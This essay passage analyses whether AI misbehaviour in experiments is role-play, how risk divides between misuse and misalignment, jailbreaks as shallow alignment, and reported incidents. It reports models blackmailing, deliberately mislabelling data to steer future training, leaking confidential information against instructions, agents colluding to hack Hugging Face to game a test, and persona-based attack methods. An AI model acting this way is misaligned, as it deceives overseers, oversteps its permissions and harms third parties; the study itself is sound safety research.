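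None of the 20 categories is persona induction. The closest may be "claims real-world experiences", which occurred in 34.5 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A model might make such a claim because it has taken on a human character, but the category includes such claims whatever their cause.

An automated audit also looked for kinds of misalignment outside the list and found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations above a threshold of about 3 cases per 100,000. This is weak evidence that no strikingly misaligned character was common in ordinary ChatGPT use. A character below the threshold could still appear up to about 290 times in 10 million replies, and the threshold assumes that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

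The data also left out the traffic where induced characters seem most likely. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations through OpenAI's API, where businesses write their own system prompts, and also temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The simulation regenerates only one reply, so it can't show a character that develops over several turns with the new model.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. OpenAI therefore still relies on people who attack the model to find the rarest failures.

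None of the studies described here measures how often a model adopts a misaligned character, so the value of one in a million used for p above is only an illustration. Measuring this rate would be harder than counting harmful answers, because a tester would also have to ask unrelated questions to see whether the bad conduct carries over to them. The tester might need millions of sessions to find one suspected induction, and would then need several questions to confirm it.

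### What each instance can reach

Most single inductions probably do little damage. A person who gets a chatbot to talk like a villain may read a few unpleasant paragraphs and close the window. The expected total harm is

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ,

where hᵢ is the average harm if instance i adopts the character. Two deployments with the same number of inductions can therefore do very different amounts of harm. If ten chatbots each give advice that costs someone $20, the total is $200. If ten agents with access to payment accounts each send a stranger $5,000, it is $50,000.

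In Qureshi's interview, Evans similarly compares a misaligned model in a chat, which might express sympathy for Hitler, with one that Anthropic gave a real codebase. The second model had become misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks, and it tried to sabotage safety research. It could do more harm because it could write code and had access to change the codebase.

The MechaHitler incident falls between these cases. Grok's public replies could each offend or influence many people, but posting text gave it less power than control of a mailbox or a bank account would have. The same fault in many office agents could have been much worse, depending on what they were allowed to do without approval.

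Attackers also choose targets that suit their goals. Someone who wants money will look for agents that can make payments, which raises p where h is already high. The average p across all sessions is then a poor predictor of the expected loss. If 99.999% of 10 million sessions are casual chats, the other 100 could account for nearly all of the expected loss.

Failures that occur together can also do more harm than the same number spread over time. A bank can investigate ten bad transfers a day, but 10,000 in one morning may overwhelm its staff and leave it without the money to cover the losses. If the bank uses the same model to detect fraud, the trigger might disable that check too.

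A developer or business can reduce h without knowing p. If each agent in the earlier example could send no more than a total of $100 without a person's approval, ten hijacked agents could take at most $1,000 without it.

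## Whether the role-play objection moves the risk to misuse

A spending limit protects a company whether an attacker gave its agent a harmful character or the agent took one on by accident. The source matters more when people decide who is responsible, or what an experiment proves. Critics of the blackmail experiments say that the models were only playing a part. If they are right, the people to worry about might be those who would assign such a part on purpose. That argument has four premises and a conclusion:

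1. When models misbehaved in experiments, they were enacting a role that the setup cued.
2. Other people can induce such roles cheaply.
3. An enacted act has the same effects as a sincere one.
4. Some people want those effects.
5. The risk therefore passes to whoever assigns the role.

If premises 2 to 4 are true, misuse is a danger whether or not premise 1 is true. All four could be true and models could still fall into harmful roles that nobody wanted. The risk would move entirely to misuse only if models never took on harmful roles unless someone deliberately assigned them. This unstated assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

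### Whether the misbehaviour was a role

The evidence for premise 1 is mixed even for the original blackmail experiment. Claude Opus 4 seems to have treated the prompt as a story, but it blackmailed more often when it said the scenario was real. Lynch and colleagues mention that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Both results are evidence against the claim that the models were knowingly playing along, but not against the claim that they were playing a character who believes the story.

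Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues gave models no obvious villain to play. They showed the models 18 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order, such as helping to run a surveillance system, on ethical grounds. They asked whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, they told the models that the developer would use conversations with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. In another, they said this about conversations labelled "compliant".

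Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls when the correct label would discourage refusals, and in 16.7% when the wrong label would discourage them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. The conversations were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Some models wrote in their reasoning that an accurate label would teach future models to obey harmful orders. Several Claude models still gave some wrong labels when they could decline to choose.

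Models from other developers gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of calls. Lynch and colleagues chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so these rates are not a fair ranking.

A critic could call this role-play too, since the prompt supplied the consequence. But the character would be the ordinary Assistant, acting on values that Anthropic had mostly meant to give it. If the persona selection model is right, the Assistant is itself a role, but one that persists across most contexts, so its values would work much like stable goals. That would make Brazilek and colleagues' contrast between role-play and stable goals less sharp. "Whoever assigns the role" would then include the developer, who assigned the Assistant role.

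### How cheaply someone can assign a role

Premise 2 is true of some models and subjects. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with little effort, but found none for Claude Fable 5. Those jailbreaks get a model to answer forbidden questions, which is easier than creating a character that misbehaves unprompted. Liu and colleagues created such a character with a few examples on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The 2025 blackmail emails would probably no longer work on a recent Claude model.

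*The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, warns that better training could make this kind of attack easier. To teach a model what is good, a developer also has to teach it what is bad. The column argues that the more cleanly the model separates the two, the easier it may be to reverse its values without changing anything else.

The column describes three ways to exploit this. Someone with access to a model's internal activity could steer its answers towards a political leader's side. Someone without that access could use a persona, as when a *New York Times* reporter drew an evil persona out of Bing's chatbot in a long conversation in February 2023. The third method changes the model's answers after it produces them. An attacker asks the model to rewrite many pieces of propaganda neutrally, which a well-aligned model readily does. The attacker then trains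 another model on the same pairs in reverse, so that it turns neutral text into propaganda. A government could run a website that passes questions to a foreign chatbot and uses the second model to edit the replies.

The evidence for a general paradox is weak. Lu and colleagues found that much of the contrast between the Assistant and other characters already exists before post-training, so alignment training did not create everything an attacker would exploit. Claude Fable 5 also resisted known attacks far better than Grok 4.5, although filters may explain some of that difference. The rewriting method is plausible, but the chatbot stays in its ordinary character throughout and nobody assigns it a harmful role, so this form of misuse falls outside the argument.

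### Whether the source matters

Someone who loses their savings to an AI agent loses the same amount whatever went on inside the model. Likewise, a model that escapes its developer's control while playing a rogue AI has still escaped. So a person can doubt that today's models really scheme and still accept premise 3.

Two identical acts can justify different levels of concern about the future, because what the model is likely to do next depends on whether the act came from role-play or a lasting goal. A model playing a scheming AI would probably use the methods such AIs use in stories, and it might stop when the cue disappears. It would also have little reason to cooperate with other copies of the same model, which may be playing different characters. A model with a lasting goal could find less familiar methods and pursue the goal in many settings.

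This difference is central to a dispute among people who worry about AI takeover. Some of them think a model playing a villain is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They argue that such a model still largely follows its pre-training text, most of which people wrote, so its abilities in that role should stay near human level. They also point out that emergent misalignment tends to produce many bad traits at once, including open malice, whereas a system working hard towards a harmful goal would pretend to be well behaved. They expect personas to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success rather than by having it imitate text.

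Others reply that a character need not be a cartoon villain to have a goal that requires it to gain power or undermine oversight. They add that AI assistants already have skills that no character in the pre-training text had, such as knowing the exact syntax for using tools, and still behave much like characters. If so, greater ability need not make a model less like a character, and developers would have more remedies. For example, they could change the characters in the pre-training text, which sharply reduced misaligned answers in *Alignment Pretraining*.

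Neither side has decisive evidence about future systems. But even if a character were limited to human-level ability, it could still be misused for fraud and extortion, which require no more than that. The person misusing the model can also make up for the character's lack of focus by choosing the target, checking the work and trying again. The role-play objection is about whether a model could take over by itself, and it does much less to rule out harm by a model directed by a determined person.

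Premise 4 is true, but the people it describes mostly do not want the characters in the experiments. Organised criminals generally seem to prefer an obedient tool to a character with its own aims. An extortionist, for example, has little use for an agent that blackmails people to avoid being replaced. The misuse risk therefore comes mostly from models that do forbidden work in respectable roles, such as the security tester in the GTG-1002 campaign, rather than from the characters in the experiments.

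### What a jailbreak says about alignment

On one view, jailbreaks are purely misuse and provide no evidence about alignment. A user who tricks a model into explaining how to make a bomb gets what they wanted, and the model pursues no goal of its own. Using a kitchen knife in a robbery doesn't make the knife misaligned. People who hold this view can treat Bing's unsettling replies in early 2023 as a separate problem, because those replies served neither Microsoft nor, it seems, the users who got them. They can also point out that con artists trick decent people into acting against their values.

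The difficulty with this view is that the model did what its user wanted even though its developer had tried to train it to refuse. The effort required also matters, because an ordinary user is unlikely to set off harmful behaviour by accident if it takes hours of expert manipulation, but much more likely to if a sentence or two is enough.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) goes further and explains most successful jailbreaks as a failure of alignment. Millière defines alignment by what a model does, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the model has values of its own. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. For example, a student may ask a model to defend a hateful position in a debate rehearsal. Helping the student would mean writing hate speech, even if the student is telling the truth about the debate.

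People can often settle conflicts between duties by judging which matters more in the circumstances. Millière cites W. D. Ross's example of someone who breaks a promise to prevent a serious accident. He argues that developers' training gives a model no comparable ability. The training reinforces habits of answering certain kinds of prompt in certain ways, and when a prompt triggers two conflicting habits, its wording and framing determine which one the model follows. Millière calls this shallow alignment. A persona helps the attacker because it emphasises helpfulness and makes harmlessness seem irrelevant.

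This account resembles Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, but it also claims that the model lacks deliberation. Millière looked for deliberation in DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In his examples, the model sometimes raised safety concerns in its reasoning but gave the harmful answer anyway. In another case, it refused in its final answer but had already included the dangerous information in its reasoning. He considers it promising that OpenAI has trained models to reason about written safety rules. However, o1, which was trained this way, still failed to resist 28% of attacks in a test of the most effective jailbreaks.

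Con artists exploit the same kind of conflict in people, for example by posing as a colleague who urgently needs a password. Millière accepts this but thinks people resist better when they have time to reflect. He does not measure the difference, and his examples come from a model that is now well behind the leading ones. Some evidence also suggests that training generalises better than he implies. The defence that Li, Wen and colleagues tested stopped most attacks that used personas outside its training set.

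If Millière is even partly right, a jailbreak can be misuse and still be evidence about alignment. The person who writes it intends the harm, but it works because emphasis can outweigh a norm the model has learned, and ordinary circumstances can also create that emphasis.

### Misconduct without a misuser

The same scenario can produce misuse in one run and misalignment in another. In some of Lynch and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 helped Marcus, the fictional founder, hide his payment to himself. In another, it worked out what he was doing, passed information from his laptop to the lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. It acted protectively, but it exposed private information without permission and could have been wrong about his guilt.

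In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. It found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim, and the leadership told it to drop the matter. After the company published the claim, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her how to get it out and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

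The testers had forbidden the simulated colleagues to suggest telling outsiders. But the system prompt told the model to do the right thing even when it was hard, and a summary of its past work described earlier warnings that had turned out well. A critic could fairly say that this cast the model as a whistleblower. But if the model was playing a role, nobody had assigned it in order to cause harm, and real companies could write much the same instructions with good intentions.

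Such conduct was rare in that scenario. Of 13 models, six never sent confidential information outside the company, and the one that did so most often did it in 3 of 20 runs. These counts exclude cases in which a model persuaded a person to send the information. Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case in which a volunteer rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution to a software project and the agent published a personal attack on him, apparently to make him change his mind.

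The most serious known case, also a real one, occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, also investigated. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were told and why they joined in.

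The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each had to retrieve a hidden code from a program by using one particular flaw, and the instructions said other methods would fail. An estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for other agents, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

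They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test would be scored. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have passed by submitting the codes.

No one had asked for the attack, and neither investigation reports a villainous persona. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues understand that the research model was neither a version trained only to be helpful nor one that OpenAI built to display dangerous tendencies. OpenAI traces the behaviour to several causes, including the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible and training that reinforced cheating.

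The setup still contained cues. The test asked for hacking, and OpenAI had left off safeguards it uses in its products. Agents also gave one another jobs. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and in 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received an assignment that traced back to that one agent. Others acted as recruiters, persuading agents to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. These were roles in the everyday sense, but other agents had assigned them, and the aim was to pass a test.

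Hundreds of these agents worked together for days, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks. This counts against the idea that they were acting out a familiar story about a rogue AI, if enacted characters have little reason to cooperate with other copies of a model. But the cooperation may have come from training. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes this carried over to settings where it had not permitted communication.

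At one point, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. This is much like the weakness Millière describes, because the agent's reasoning contained the right objection but a message that emphasised going ahead outweighed it. The deadline also resembles the time pressure that con artists put on people. Some agents refused to take part because the attack was unethical.

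The message board could not verify who wrote a message, so an outsider who gained access could have posted the same "GO". That would have been misuse of the same weakness. OpenAI warns that other people may deliberately use models with comparable abilities to carry out attacks.

The surrounding context also had a large effect. In later tests on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software. A developer can therefore unintentionally make dangerous conduct far more likely through its choice of setup. The tests can't establish whether a missing persona caused the attack, because the system prompt and software together change much more than the model's role.

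The account of what went wrong in training comes from OpenAI, because the independent investigation did not cover that question. Wijk and colleagues had six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

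### Removing, moving or dividing the risk

Whether "moves" is the right word depends on how often harmful cues arise without an attacker. Suppose that an attacker supplies a cue in a share *a* of all sessions and that one arises by accident in a share *c*. The chance of a harmful act in a randomly chosen session is then

a × pₐ + c × p_c + (1 − a − c) × p₀,

where pₐ, p_c and p₀ are the chances of a harmful act after an attacker's cue, after an accidental cue and with no cue. The role-play objection implies that p₀ is close to zero. That leaves the other two terms. The risk disappears only if both of them are also close to zero, and it moves to misuse only if the accidental term is.

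Accidental cues can cause more harmful acts than attackers' cues, even when attackers' cues are much more likely to work. Suppose that across a million sessions, attackers supply 10 cues and half of them work, while 10,000 cues arise by accident and 1 in 1,000 works. Attackers then cause five harmful acts and accidents cause ten. The attackers' five might still do more damage, because attackers can choose agents with access to money or private data.

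| | What would have to be true | Who is responsible | What a blackmail experiment is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk disappears | Harmful cues never reach working agents, or no longer affect them | Nobody, as there is no harm | How a model continues one story |
| The risk moves to misuse | Harmful cues come only from people who want harm | Mainly the attacker, and the developer for foreseeable misuse | What an attacker could achieve with similar text |
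| The risk is divided | Attackers, accidents and training all contribute | The attacker, the developer and the business that deploys the agent, in proportions that vary by case | The chance of harm after one cue, which says nothing about how often the cue occurs |

The evidence best fits a risk divided between misuse and misalignment. GTG-1002 involved a misuser, but the attack on Hugging Face did not. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode lies between them, because xAI's instructions and users' posts both contributed to a result that xAI did not intend. The Hugging Face case also suggests that p₀ is not negligible, contrary to the role-play objection, or at least that "role" would have to cover any influence of training and circumstances. A definition that broad would no longer distinguish role-play from misalignment.

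An attacker who induces a misaligned character in an office agent is to blame for the harm. Contrary to what the argument implies, this does not excuse a developer whose model obeys any stranger's email, or a business that lets the agent make large payments unchecked.

When there is no attacker, the developer bears more responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that its monitoring at the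 time was not running on these tests. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Anyone who attributes misbehaviour to a role has to interpret the experiments differently for misalignment than for misuse. Researchers studying misalignment need to know whether the conduct persists when the setup changes, and how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. If they are studying misuse, they should let testers keep improving the cue, because attackers will do the same. Aengus Lynch tried hundreds of prompts, which makes the blackmail result weaker evidence of what the model would do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave, but a realistic picture of how a patient attacker would work.
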